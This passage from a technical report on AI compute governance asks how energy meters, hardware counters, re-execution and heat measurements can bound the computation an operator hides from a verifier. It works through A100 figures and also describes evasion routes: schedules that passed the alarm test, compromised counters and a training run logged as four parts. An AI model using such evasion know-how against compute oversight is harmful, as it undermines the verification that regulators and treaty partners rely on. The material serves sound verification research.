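chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak rate that the work could realistically achieve. Suppose an operator declares 10^24 fp16 operations on H100s, which have a peak of about 990 trillion operations a second. At 50 per cent utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say is already common in training, the work would take about 560,000 chip-hours. If the meters show 700,000 active chip-hours, the operator would have to explain the other 140,000. At the same utilisation, the chips could have performed another 2.5 × 10^23 operations in that time.

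The weakness of this method is that the verifier has to assume a utilisation rate, which Baker and colleagues say can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent but the operator achieves 50, the operator can finish the declared work in four-fifths of the expected hours and use the rest for something else. If the assumed rate is too high, an honest operator with inefficient software can't account for all its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest choosing a rate that others have achieved on similar work, and helping operators to reach it. As with the energy tests, the verifier also needs separate evidence that the declared operations took place.

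A PDU meter also can't show how many of a server's eight chips were active. A cautious verifier would count all eight whenever the server was busy, which could leave an honest operator with unexplained chip-hours.

Baker and colleagues propose taking readings so often, or at such unpredictable times, that an operator could not slow the chips just before each one. They also propose tamper-evident packaging and cameras. As a precedent for collecting the data, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors read monitoring devices on site while the facility's owner supervises. The owner could inspect a random sample of the devices to check that they recorded nothing else.

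### The building feed

A meter on the building feed is simpler to install, but it also measures the power used by cooling, networks, storage and lighting. At Meta's site, 83,000 chips at the planned limit of 960 watts each would draw about 80 megawatts, a little over half of the site's 150. The network between racks takes another 8 or 9 per cent. Cooling power also changes with the weather, so a higher reading in summer need not mean that the chips did more work. Over ten months of 2025, daily peaks in mechanical power at one of the site's main switchboards rose in summer and sometimes exceeded the planners' estimates.

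The usual correction for these extra loads is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1 would mean all the electricity reached the computing equipment. Epoch AI cites a US data-centre report that gives 2023 averages of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities and 1.43 for all data centres. If a building used 10 gigawatt-hours, its computing equipment would have received 8.8 at the AI average and 7.0 at the overall average. These averages are now three years old, and a given site's PUE on a given day may differ from both.

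The Federation of American Scientists' *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* gives about 1.1 as a good PUE for an AI training cluster. It notes that PUE does not measure how efficiently the equipment uses the electricity it receives. For instance, electricity used by a server's fans or lost in its power supplies counts as use by computing equipment. So after applying the PUE, a verifier still has to separate the chips' electricity use from the rest of the server's, for example with a multiplier like Epoch AI's.

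Operators normally calculate their own PUE. To check it, a verifier could meter both the building feed and the supply to the computing equipment. At Meta, each main switchboard supplies about 3 megawatts to both computing and cooling, so one meter per switchboard would not separate the two loads. The operator's control system already records the load on such equipment every second, but a verifier would need its own sealed meters or a way to test the operator's.

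### Utility and official records

The utility's meter is already installed and does not belong to the operator. The utility bills from it, so it has a reason to keep the meter accurate. The US standard for such meters, ANSI C12.20, has accuracy classes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 per cent, and large customers' meters commonly record use every 15 minutes. A verifier would need legal access to the data or the operator's consent, but no new equipment. But if a state were checking a rival, the utility might answer to the same government as the operator.

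Americans for Responsible Innovation's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* explains that utilities and grid operators can track a facility's total load but can't see how much goes to computing and how much to cooling. In most places, nobody outside the company can see the full breakdown. Their records also omit electricity generated on site. For example, xAI ran 20 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Tennessee before the site had its full grid connection.

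Public records are even less detailed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says the United States has no standard federal or state requirement for data centres to report their energy use, so operators choose what to disclose. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveys utilities and commercial buildings, and the Federation of American Scientists has proposed adding questions to identify data centres. It also proposes a voluntary reporting programme, then a mandatory one that might cover sites with more than 10 megawatts of computing equipment. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require the EIA to set a standard method covering computing, cooling, power sources and backup generators. Under its plan, a third party would anonymise the sensitive data before publication. The published data would be useful for planning the grid, but a verifier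 needs figures for a named site.

The European Union goes further in its Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report energy use and other indicators every year. The public sees only aggregated figures from the EU database, and the directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. Operators report their own figures, and an annual total is too coarse to show when the work was done.

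### The measuring points compared

| Measuring point | Who controls it | Accuracy | How often it reads | Other equipment included | What it takes to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's own sensor | Operator | About ±5% on most cards tested; A100 and H100 can miss short changes | About 10 times a second | Memory and other parts of the chip's board | Nothing; already built in |
| Meter or probe on the chip's supply | Verifier, if it installs and guards the device | Just over 2% at 400 watts for one in-line meter; Kimpson's coil does not measure energy | Thousands of times a second or more | Same as the chip's sensor; may miss power from the slot | One device per chip, and possibly redesigned servers |
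| Server or rack PDU | Operator, unless the verifier supplies or seals the meter | Varies; Meta's rack power supplies read too high | Every few seconds to every minute in the cases above | Processors, memory, fans, drives and power-supply losses; sometimes switches or cooling | One meter per server or rack, with seals and cameras |
| Building feed | Operator, unless the verifier supplies or seals the meter | Depends on the meter; separating out the chips adds a larger error | Up to once a second | Everything in the building, including cooling | A few meters |
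| Utility record | Utility or grid operator | Typically within 0.5% for the site's total | Commonly every 15 minutes | Everything on the site that uses grid power | Legal access or consent |

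## Calculating how much hidden computation an energy total allows

Even a perfect meter gives the verifier only a total in joules, and very different amounts of computation can use the same total energy. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much computation an operator could hide this way. For one A100, their worst-case upper limit on hidden computation is 1.16 times the work the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format.

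### Many workloads, one total

An A100 that performs 10^17 fp16 operations at 2.19 picojoules each, the highest energy per operation measured in that format, uses about 0.22 megajoules (a megajoule is a million joules, or 0.28 kilowatt-hours). It uses about the same energy if it performs 2 × 10^17 operations at 1.10 picojoules each, the lowest measured. Although each workload has one energy total, many workloads can share that total, so a verifier can at most find the smallest and largest numbers of operations that fit it.

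More frequent readings don't shrink the set if the operator can vary the energy per operation and the overhead freely within their ranges. Only the average energy per operation affects the total, so a verifier learns no more about the number of operations from a detailed power trace than from the energy total. Real chips are less flexible, since there are limits on how fast their power can change and their firmware adjusts the clock in its own way. Kimpson and colleagues think a verifier who modelled these constraints could probably learn more from the trace, but they did not try it.

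In an earlier, more hopeful proposal, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggested multiplying a chip's power at each moment by its operations per joule and adding up the results. The verifier would estimate the operations per joule from measurements such as the chip's power, temperature, cooling and wear. They thought the error could be small for any given workload, but a verifier who didn't know the workload might be left with several possible counts.

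An operator can cheat even when the list of possible counts is short. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server could have done 100 units of workload A or 200 of workload B, and a second server 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator who did 200 of each could claim the 100-unit option on both servers and produce 100 units of each kind of work as proof, hiding the other 200 units. Baker and colleagues would reject a set of claims if another possible set would have produced more work from the same servers.

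### Splitting the energy and setting the alarm

Kimpson and colleagues divide the metered energy E into three parts:

E = (cost per declared operation × N) + (cost per hidden operation × X) + overhead energy

N is the number of operations the operator declares, and X is the number it hides. Both energy-per-operation figures are averages over the period. The verifier knows E from the meter and N from the declaration, but knows the two per-operation figures and the overhead only within ranges.

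Measuring the overhead once and subtracting it from the energy total could miss hidden computation. The operator controls the fans, the clock and the chip's idle states, so it could lower the overhead after the measurement and use the saved energy for hidden work.

The verifier raises an alarm only if the energy exceeds the ceiling for honest work, with every declared operation costing as much as it could and the overhead at its highest:

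E > (highest cost per declared operation × N) + highest overhead energy

There is no matching alarm for low readings, because the team assumes that the declared work really ran. The rule protects an honest operator whose data happens to take more energy to process, but it also gives the same allowance to operators who don't need it.

### The energy cap

Putting the three-part sum into the alarm condition shows how much energy hidden work can use without setting off the alarm. It is the energy that the declared work and the overhead could honestly have used but did not. Three choices give an operator the most hidden operations: running the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeping the overhead as low as possible, and running the hidden work in its cheapest form. The result is the energy cap:

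X ≤ [(R − r) × N + ΔE₀] ÷ q

R and r are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead energy, and q is the lowest energy per hidden operation.

For declared fp16 work on the A100, R is 2.19 picojoules and r is 1.10. Almost all of that gap comes from the values being multiplied, which a meter does not record. Timing the work would not help much either. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* describes a 2024 study in which the A100's average running time for a given format stayed the same to within microseconds, whatever the values. The low-energy and high-energy versions of the declared work therefore look alike in both the operator's schedule and its operation count.

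R and r both include a share of the chip's overhead, but this does not distort the cap. The chip ran at nearly the same speed in both cases, so the share is nearly the same in each, and subtracting one from the other cancels it.

To find the range of the overhead, the team measured an A100's power in five states with no work running:

- before any program had opened the chip;
- after a program had opened it;
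- with data loaded in its memory;
- immediately after a heavy computation;
- after a minute of cooling.

They took five readings in each state. The lowest of the 25 was 62.9 watts on the cold chip and the highest was 96.2 watts just after heavy work. After that peak, the power fell to 76.5 watts by the fifth reading in that state. The team kept the peak because an operator could leave the chip in that condition without a meter showing it. Using the median of each state instead would have cut the range from 33 watts to 24. They then lowered the minimum and raised the maximum by 5 per cent to allow for error in the chip's sensor, which gives 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a range of 41.2 watts.

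One more operation adds an estimated 0.53 picojoules to a running chip's energy use in int8 and 0.77 in fp16. For q, the team used the lower 95 per cent confidence limits of these estimates, 0.51 and 0.76. If these limits are too low, the formula overstates how much computation an operator can hide, which is the safer error for a verifier.

The cap requires only that each hidden operation add at least q joules, however the chip runs it. This is a weaker condition than power rising linearly with the number of operations across every kind of work.

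Dividing the cap by the chip's capacity, the number of operations it could do at full speed in the declared format, turns it into a share. Writing h for declared use, the declared operations as a fraction of capacity, gives:

energy cap = h × (R − r) ÷ q + ΔP₀ ÷ (q × F)

Here ΔP₀ is the 41.2-watt range of overhead power and F is the peak speed in the declared format. If the declared work is in fp16 and the hidden work is in int8, the A100's energy cap is about 2.14h + 0.26. Each extra 10 per cent of capacity that the operator declares allows hidden work worth another 21 per cent.

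### The capacity cap

If an operator declares work that fully uses a chip, the chip has no time left for hidden computation, even though the energy total alone would allow an amount equal to 2.39 times the chip's capacity.

At peak speed, declared work takes up a fraction h of the period, so hidden work has at most the remaining 1 − h. How many operations fit into that time depends on how fast the hidden format runs. Let γ be the peak speed of the hidden format divided by that of the declared one. NVIDIA's *A100 datasheet* gives int8 twice the peak speed of fp16, so int8 hidden work has γ = 2, while hidden fp16 work has γ = 1. Then:

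capacity cap = (1 − h) × γ

The hidden share β is the smaller of the energy cap and the capacity cap, since hidden work has to stay within both. It can be greater than 1 because capacity is measured in the declared format. A chip that spends half its time on declared fp16 work could use the other half to do as many int8 operations as it could do in fp16 over the whole period.

Declaring more work raises one cap, because it provides more cover for hidden work, and lowers the other, because it leaves less time. The operator decides how much to declare, so a verifier who wants a guarantee has to assume the worst case, where the caps are equal. For int8 hidden work, solving 2.14h + 0.26 = 2 − 2h gives h = 0.42. At that level of declared use, both caps are 1.16.

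### One A100 for one hour

The same result in joules and operations, for an A100 that the operator declares to be 42 per cent used for an hour, looks like this:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in fp16 | 312 × 10^12 per second × 3,600 seconds | 1.12 × 10^18 operations |
| Declared work | 42% of capacity | 0.47 × 10^18 operations |
| Slack in the declared work | (2.19 − 1.10) picojoules × 0.47 × 10^18 | 0.51 megajoules |
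| Slack in the overhead | 41.2 watts × 3,600 seconds | 0.15 megajoules |
| Hidden int8 operations the slack pays for | 0.66 megajoules ÷ 0.51 picojoules | 1.30 × 10^18 operations |
| Hidden int8 operations that fit in the free time | 624 × 10^12 per second × 58% of 3,600 seconds | 1.30 × 10^18 operations |
| Hidden share | 1.30 ÷ 1.12 | 1.16 |

The slack is only 0.18 kilowatt-hours, but at 0.51 picojoules an operation, the chip could have run about 1.77 × 10^18 operations in total, nearly four times what the operator declared. More than three-quarters of the slack comes from the declared work, which is also the part a verifier can reduce most. Kimpson notes that the limit tightens sharply once the verifier can rerun that work.

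Applying both caps at other levels of declared use gives the following limits:

| Declared use | Energy cap, hidden int8 | Capacity cap, hidden int8 | Hidden share, int8 | Hidden share, fp16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 34% | 0.99 | 1.32 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
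| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An operator could therefore hide some work on a chip it declares to be idle, because the difference in power draw between a cold chip and a warm one would be enough to run the chip at about a quarter of its capacity.

The worst case occurs at an ordinary level of use. Baker and colleagues say training commonly reaches about 50 per cent of peak, where the limit on hidden computation is still 1.00, so an operator could get close to the maximum without declaring anything suspicious.

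### If the hidden work must be fp16

The 1.16 figure assumes that the hidden work uses int8, which is unlikely if the work is training a frontier model, the activity that most worries regulators. Kimpson and colleagues argue that int8 is not viable for training such a model from scratch, and that anyone doing so secretly would almost certainly use fp16 or bf16, with running totals in fp32.

If the verifier accepts that argument, both caps are lower, because hidden operations use at least 0.76 picojoules each instead of 0.51 and run no faster than the declared ones. The worst case drops to 0.66 of the chip's peak, at 34 per cent declared use. For an A100, that is about 7.4 × 10^17 hidden operations an hour. If every chip could hide that much, about 62,000 A100s could hide 10^26 operations in 90 days.

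The limit could also be higher than 1.16. Kimpson and colleagues treat int8 as the A100's least energy-intensive arithmetic, but NVIDIA's datasheet also lists int4, a 4-bit format, at 1,248 trillion operations per second, four times the fp16 speed. Nobody has measured how much energy an int4 operation uses in this setting. Even if it used as much as an int8 operation, the same formula would give a worst case of about 1.56, at 61 per cent declared use. Allowing for int4 matters little for catching secret training, for which even int8 is unsuitable, but it matters more for a rule that counts every operation equally, whatever its format.

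### A schedule that passed the test

The formula gives an upper limit. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all reach their most favourable values in the same period, but nobody has shown that one chip can do this, so the true maximum could be lower than 1.16.

Kimpson and colleagues tested how much of the limit an operator could use by running schedules on another A100 that included hidden int8 work and still passed the alarm test. The most successful schedule hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity at 21.6 per cent declared use. The most an operator could hide on an A100, if it chose the best level of declared use for hiding work, is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 of capacity. The team concludes that a power meter constrains hidden computation "only weakly on its own".

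At 21.6 per cent declared use, the formula gives 0.72. Most of the difference between that and the schedule's 0.41 comes from overhead. The formula assumes hidden work can use the whole 41.2-watt overhead range, which is worth 0.26 of capacity, but the schedule seems to have gained nothing from it. The high-energy and low-energy versions of its declared work differed by 1.02 picojoules per operation, and its hidden work used 0.54, so without any gain from overhead it could hide 0.216 × 1.02 ÷ 0.54, or 0.41. The remaining difference arises because these values are slightly less favourable to hiding work than the formula's extremes of 1.09 and 0.51.

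Time accounts for the rest of the gap between 0.41 and 1.16. The capacity cap uses published peak speeds, but the team's programs reached only 246.9 trillion operations per second in fp16, about 79 per cent of the peak, and 307.7 trillion in int8, about half. At those speeds, the cheating schedule no longer fitted into its period once declared use passed about 24 per cent, far below the 42 per cent at which the limit is highest. For declared use up to 24 per cent, the formula gives at most 0.77. Kimpson and colleagues don't offer 0.77 as a limit, since an operator with better software might get closer to the published peaks.

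They also recalculated the worst case with the speeds they achieved and got 0.91. That is a share of the lower capacity at those speeds, so it comes to about 8 × 10^17 hidden operations an hour, compared with 1.3 × 10^18 at the published speeds.

### Assumptions behind the figures

The verifier has to trust the meter, and Kimpson and colleagues treat it as perfect. Random noise in the readings should average out over a long enough period, but the error from a meter that always reads a few per cent low would not, and the operator could hide that much more energy use.

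The team read the chip's own energy counter instead of an external meter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100. The team allowed for a 5 per cent error, which accounts for 7.9 of the 41.2 watts of overhead uncertainty. A meter on the supply would also measure cooling and power conversion losses, which would widen the range. This would raise the worst case only modestly, because time also limits the hidden work there. By the same formula, another 10 watts of uncertainty would raise it by about 0.03.

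The verifier must also establish, by other means, that the declared work ran, and in the declared format. Researchers have proposed cryptographic protocols for proving that training took place, but these depend on the operator's cooperation. The format matters because an operation on the A100 used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules across all the formats tested, a range about 17 times as wide as the one within fp16. If an operator could pass off low-energy int8 work as fp32, the energy cap would hardly restrict hidden computation, and only the free time on the chip would limit it.

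All the figures come from one model of chip, and other models would need their own measurements. The schedules that passed the test ran on a different card from the one that supplied the ranges, but cards of this model agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent.

The largest gap in the measurements is that the team could not control the clock speed. A real operator could slow the chip down to lower its voltage, which would reduce the energy per operation to below 1.10 picojoules for declared work and below 0.51 for hidden work. Both changes would raise the energy cap. If both figures fell by the factor of 1.5 that Kimpson and colleagues assume for voltage, while the highest energy per operation for honest work stayed the same, the formula would give a worst case of about 1.5 instead of 1.16. This rough estimate is probably too high, because a slower chip would also have less capacity for hidden work.

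The 0.51 picojoule figure, by contrast, makes the limit a generous estimate of how much useful computation could escape notice on one chip. It is the energy used per operation when multiplying zeros, which produces nothing of value, and hidden operations that gave useful results would each use more. Kimpson and colleagues offer no version of the limit for a whole facility, where the operator could also choose how to divide the declared work among its chips.

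## Narrowing the limit with clock readings, repeated runs and the counters

The limit of 1.16 applies to a verifier who has a perfect meter, knows that the declared work ran and has checked its number format. Kimpson and colleagues also calculated how far the limit falls when the verifier knows or assumes more. Some reductions come from checks, such as running the declared work again. Others come from assumptions about what the operator would want to hide, which give false assurance if the operator wants to hide something else. The team's lowest limit was 0.030, but nobody can achieve it today because it requires a trustworthy reading of the chip's clock.

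### Reading the clock

A chip's voltage depends on its clock speed, so a verifier who knew the clock speed could look up the voltage and remove one source of doubt about the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues list three ways to learn the clock speed, none of which is ready to use: the chip could sign its own clock readings, the facility could lock the clock at an agreed speed, or a sensor outside the chip could pick up the clock's electromagnetic signal.

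The team gives no limit for this step, partly because they could not vary the clock speed of their A100s. For the same reason, the fp16 range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules reflects almost no variation in clock speed, so a clock reading would mainly confirm that the limit of 1.16 applies. If the operator could choose the clock speed unobserved, the limit might be higher, perhaps about 1.5 on a rough estimate.

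### Running the declared work again

In re-execution, the verifier runs the declared work on hardware it trusts and measures the energy. It uses the operator's actual data, so it no longer has to allow for values that would have taken more energy to multiply. The gap of 1.09 picojoules between the most and least energy a declared operation could use then shrinks to any remaining difference in energy use between the verifier's chips and the operator's.

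Kimpson and colleagues assume a remaining difference of 0.05 picojoules, which lowers the limit to 0.34 and moves the worst case to 83 per cent declared use. Over an hour, an A100 at that level would have 0.05 megajoules of slack in its declared work and 0.15 in its overhead, enough for about 3.8 × 10^17 hidden int8 operations. Re-execution does not reduce the slack in overhead, so the formula would still give a limit of 0.26 even if the two sets of chips matched exactly.

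The 0.05 is an assumption, although the team measured part of it. The 2 to 3 per cent spread between A100s corresponds to 0.02 to 0.04 picojoules, which gives a limit of 0.29 to 0.32. For chips from different makers, the team tries a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which raises the limit to 0.54. Nobody has measured the real difference between chip generations, firmware versions or cooling systems. A verifier would do best to keep some chips of every model the operator uses.

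Re-execution also gains the verifier very little without a clock reading, because the verifier measures the energy at its own clock speed and the operator's chips may have run at another. If the verifier measured 2.19 picojoules per operation, a chip running at a lower voltage might have used only 1.46, assuming the voltage factor of 1.5. That leaves 0.73 picojoules of uncertainty, two-thirds of the gap that re-execution was supposed to close, and the formula gives a limit just under 1. Kimpson and colleagues likewise put the limit at about 1 for a verifier who has the meter, the declaration and re-execution but no clock reading.

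The energy test needs separate evidence that the declared work took place, and re-execution can also supply this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which data-centre operators keep registries of what their chips did. A data centre that both sides trust then repeats part of the work and checks that it matches the declaration. The trusted site could in principle report only whether the work matched. However, the operator would have to hand over its code, which may expose the design and weights of its models, so the site might need new hardware or very strict security.

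The verifier also needs to know that the work it repeats is the work the chips actually ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches that traffic. Baker and colleagues describe an alternative in which the chips certify logged data about each workload, which a trusted cluster or secure hardware can check later. This relies on the chips' own security features, so a flaw in those features could undermine both the count and the repeated run.

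### Assuming what the hidden work looks like

Re-execution cannot show how much energy a hidden operation uses, because the operator never declares the operation. The 0.51 picojoules in the formula comes from multiplying zeros in int8. To estimate the energy used by operations that do useful work, Kimpson and colleagues measured a transformer block, the unit that language models repeat many times. They took one trained layer of the language model Pythia-6.9B, converted it to int8 and ran it on data from real text. They added different numbers of these blocks to a fixed ten-second window and measured how much the energy rose.

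They tested two shapes of the block with different shares of their arithmetic in attention, which still ran in fp16. Each extra operation took 2.54 picojoules in one shape and 3.21 in the other. At 2.53 picojoules, the lower confidence limit for the shape that used less energy, the same slack could power about a fifth as many hidden operations, so the limit on them falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

This large reduction rests on only two configurations of one layer. The team calls it a case study and does not claim that all useful computation uses this much energy. Some probably uses less. In the matrix tests, ordinary numbers took almost twice as much energy as zeros, which suggests that a plain int8 multiplication of useful data might add roughly 1 to 1.2 picojoules. The formula would then give a limit of 0.15 to 0.18, more than double the 0.071.

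The verifier could instead assume that the hidden work runs in fp16, as secret training on an A100 probably would. With re-execution and a known clock, that assumption gives a limit of 0.23. Both assumptions change the same quantity, the least energy a hidden operation could use, so the verifier can't simply multiply the reductions they give.

The fp16 assumption is less reliable on newer chips. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* describes an NVIDIA training run on 6,144 GB200 chips that mixed bf16 with fp8 and the 4-bit format NVFP4. The A100 has no circuits for fp8 or NVFP4, so they don't affect the 0.23 figure. A verifier repeating the calculation for a newer chip would have to account for both formats.

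### Reducing the uncertainty about overhead

The low end of the overhead range of 59.8 to 101.0 watts was measured on a cold chip that no program had opened. A chip doing both declared and hidden work would have data in its memory throughout, so Kimpson and colleagues recalculated the range from the 15 of 25 readings in which a program and its data were loaded. The width of the range shrank from 41.2 watts to 31.3, and the limit fell from 0.071 to 0.059. Without the transformer assumption, the same change lowers the limit from 0.34 to 0.28. The original limit falls proportionally much less, from 1.16 to 1.12.

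Overhead still accounts for about 70 per cent of the 0.059 limit. If the verifier had a trusted reading of the overhead from the site, only about 8.5 watts of measurement error would remain, and the limit would fall to 0.030.

A verifier could use such a reading without assuming anything about the hidden work. Combining it with re-execution and a known clock in the same formula gives about 0.14. Adding the transformer assumption lowers this to 0.030.

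The table lists the checks and assumptions separately. Its last column simply scales up the single-chip limit to show how many A100s an operator would need to hide 10^26 operations in 90 days if every chip reached that limit.

| Checks the verifier performs | Assumptions about the operator | Limit (β) | A100s needed to hide 10^26 operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | None | 1.16 | 36,000 |
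| Format, re-execution | None | About 1 | 41,000 |
| Format, re-execution, clock | None | 0.34 | 120,000 |
| Format, re-execution, clock, overhead | None | 0.14 | 290,000 |
| Format, re-execution, clock | Hidden work runs in fp16 | 0.23 | 180,000 |
| Format, re-execution, clock | Hidden work costs at least 2.53 picojoules per operation | 0.071 | 580,000 |
| Format, re-execution, clock | As above, and the chip is never cold | 0.059 | 700,000 |
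| Format, re-execution, clock, overhead | Hidden work costs at least 2.53 picojoules per operation | 0.030 | 1.4 million |

### What the counters could add

Several of the missing facts are ones the chip already records. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* shows that two counters are enough to estimate how hard an NVIDIA chip is working:

utilisation = share of cycles in which the tensor cores are active × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

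On an H100, for example, the tensor cores run at up to 1,830 megahertz and have a peak of 989 trillion fp16 operations per second. If they were active in half the cycles at 1,464 megahertz, utilisation would be 40 per cent, or about 396 trillion operations per second.

NVIDIA's engineers tested this on 500 matrix multiplications of random size for each chip and format. The counters read 1 to 2 percentage points too high on average in most cases, mainly because the chip pads matrices with zeros to fit its fixed block sizes. After a correction for padding, the H100 estimates were within 2 points at least 99 per cent of the time. A verifier comparing the count with electricity use might prefer the uncorrected figure, since the padding uses energy too.

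The team also compared the counters with the utilisation figures that training software reported for 608 jobs on H100s. The average difference was about 6 percentage points, and the engineers traced some of the largest gaps to errors in the software. In one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54 per cent utilisation while the counters gave 26. The software's formula used too large a width for part of the model, which inflated the operation count about threefold. An operator could make the same mistake in good faith when declaring its work, and an untampered counter would reveal it.

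These counters do not show the number format. A GB200's tensor cores can be equally active in bf16 and NVFP4 but perform up to four times as many operations in NVFP4. The engineers obtained counts for each format, but with a profiling tool that examines one workload at a time. A governance counter would have to record the format continuously.

The meter is unlikely to fill this gap. At the speeds Kimpson and colleagues reached on an A100, multiplying zeros would draw roughly 240 watts in int8 and 270 in fp16. The values being multiplied can change either figure by almost a factor of two.

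Power is much easier to predict when the format is known. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* fitted a straight line between utilisation and power over almost 3,000 training runs on six GPU models. The typical error was around 10 per cent with one line for each GPU, and around 1 per cent with a separate line for each format and batch size. A verifier who knew the format and batch size could set a much tighter upper limit on honest energy use.

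The same experiments show how a counter could clear an honest operator. With a batch size of one, utilisation was below 1.3 per cent, but the chips drew about 60 per cent as much power as with a batch of 128. A verifier with only a meter might suspect a large hidden workload. But every run was cooperative and used the same short input text, so the 1 per cent error is weak evidence of how large the error would be if an operator chose the data to mislead.

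### Comparing an honest counter and a compromised one

Nobody has tested a tamper-resistant counter together with an independent meter. Kimpson and colleagues leave that combination to future work, so what follows is reasoning from their model.

If the counter is accurate and attested, its total includes any hidden work, and the meter gives the verifier a reason to believe that total. The counter also supplies the clock speed, the format and the utilisation, which the meter can't measure. With those readings and re-execution, the verifier could limit hidden work to about 0.34 of capacity even if the operation total were wrong. The total might be wrong if someone paused the count or a power cut erased it, while the clock and format readings continued normally.

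If the operator has compromised the whole counter, those other readings may also be false, because they would probably share its firmware and signing key. An operator who could forge the total could also report a clock speed that explained the extra energy. The limit would then return to about 1, or somewhat higher if a lower voltage also reduced the energy each hidden operation used. If the operator could falsify the format too, the energy total would hardly limit hidden work at all. The counter therefore tightens the energy test most when the operator hasn't tampered with it and the verifier has the least need for the test.

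The meter would still reveal a crude forgery. An A100 with a count of zero should draw no more than 101 watts, the top of the overhead range. If it drew 300 watts for a day, the verifier would know the count was wrong even if the chip had signed it. Hidden work small enough to fit within the overhead range would go undetected.

The verifier would therefore be safer getting the clock speed from a source that does not depend on the counter's firmware, such as an external sensor. Alternatives inside the chip also have weaknesses. One alternative is the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can attest to what it runs. Ansari reports that the versions on current GPUs did not support workloads spread over several GPUs, whereas frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

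Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that a resourceful operator can modify or virtualise a GPU, so they look for signs of use in the timing and memory behaviour of test computations instead of relying on built-in counters. Kimpson and colleagues object that those tests still run on the operator's untrusted hardware.

Even a correct count that agrees with the meter would not establish the size of a particular training run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns of FLOP "laundering", in which an operator brings in the results of earlier computation as if they were ordinary data. The new run's total would then omit the operations that produced those results. The paper proposes a log that adds up the counts from all the chips and records the hash and size of any outside data. For a million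 sources, the log would take up about 30 megabytes.

### Two prototypes that estimate training operations

A researcher has also tried to estimate the number of training operations directly from a machine's readings, without seeing the code. The first prototype ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer from NVIDIA, and used the processors' power draw and the memory controller's activity. It subtracted estimates for memory traffic and other overhead from the energy used above idle, then divided the remainder by a calibrated energy per operation.

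The researcher tested it on 21 small training workloads, all in fp32. Each of 200 trials used 14 workloads for calibration and the other seven for testing. The average error was 4.5 per cent, but in 59 per cent of trials at least one workload was off by more than 10 per cent. None of the tests were adversarial.

The second prototype used two NVIDIA V100s, which are older data-centre chips, and added the traffic on the link between them as a third input. Over 88 workloads in fp16, the simple estimate had a median error of 12.9 per cent with power alone and 15.1 per cent with all three inputs. A small neural network that used features of all three inputs reduced the error to 10.4 per cent.

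The researcher then played the role of the operator and ran workloads designed to mislead the estimator. Most had little effect, but the most successful approach raised the median error to about 25 per cent, and the worst single estimate was 41 per cent too low. With that error, a run of 1.7 × 10^26 operations would be estimated at 10^26. The neural network, which had been the most accurate on ordinary runs, was also the easiest to mislead. In a separate test, the program that detects when jobs start and end recorded one training run as four, which could put each part below a reporting threshold.

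These errors can't be compared with the hidden share, because the prototypes estimate the arithmetic in a job they assume is training, while the hidden share allows for any computation the chip could run. The tests also made the verifier's task easier, because the readings came from the machines' own sensors and the simulated operator was not allowed to alter them.

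## Checking the electricity record against heat and other emissions

Almost all the electricity a chip uses leaves it as heat, and a trace escapes as radio waves or as light in optical cables. Measuring the heat can therefore show whether the electricity meter recorded everything, but it adds almost no information about how many operations the chip performed. Two workloads that use the same energy warm the coolant equally, even if one performs more operations, so adding a perfect heat meter to a perfect electricity meter would leave the A100's worst-case limit on hidden computation at 1.16.

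### Power that bypasses the meter

Chips could run on unrecorded electricity from a second supply, from a generator or battery behind the meter, or through a meter that has been tampered with, but their heat would still have to leave the building. If more heat leaves than the metered electricity could produce, something inside is drawing unmetered power. If less heat leaves, some may be escaping by a route the verifier does not measure, or some of the electricity may be going elsewhere.

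The heat and electricity measurements have to cover the same equipment. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, add heat from their own motors to the heat they remove, so heat measured outdoors should match the whole building's electricity use. Heat measured inside the hall should match the electricity that reaches the computing equipment.

Heat measurements have to cover a long enough period, because coolant stores heat. A hundred tonnes of water absorbs about 116 kilowatt-hours when it warms by 1 °C, as much heat as a 1-megawatt hall gives off in seven minutes. Over a whole day this storage hardly matters, unless the site has large tanks of chilled water.

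### Measuring heat in a liquid-cooled hall

In a liquid-cooled hall, pumps push coolant through metal plates attached to the chips. The heat it carries away is:

heat per second = kilograms of coolant per second × heat capacity × temperature rise

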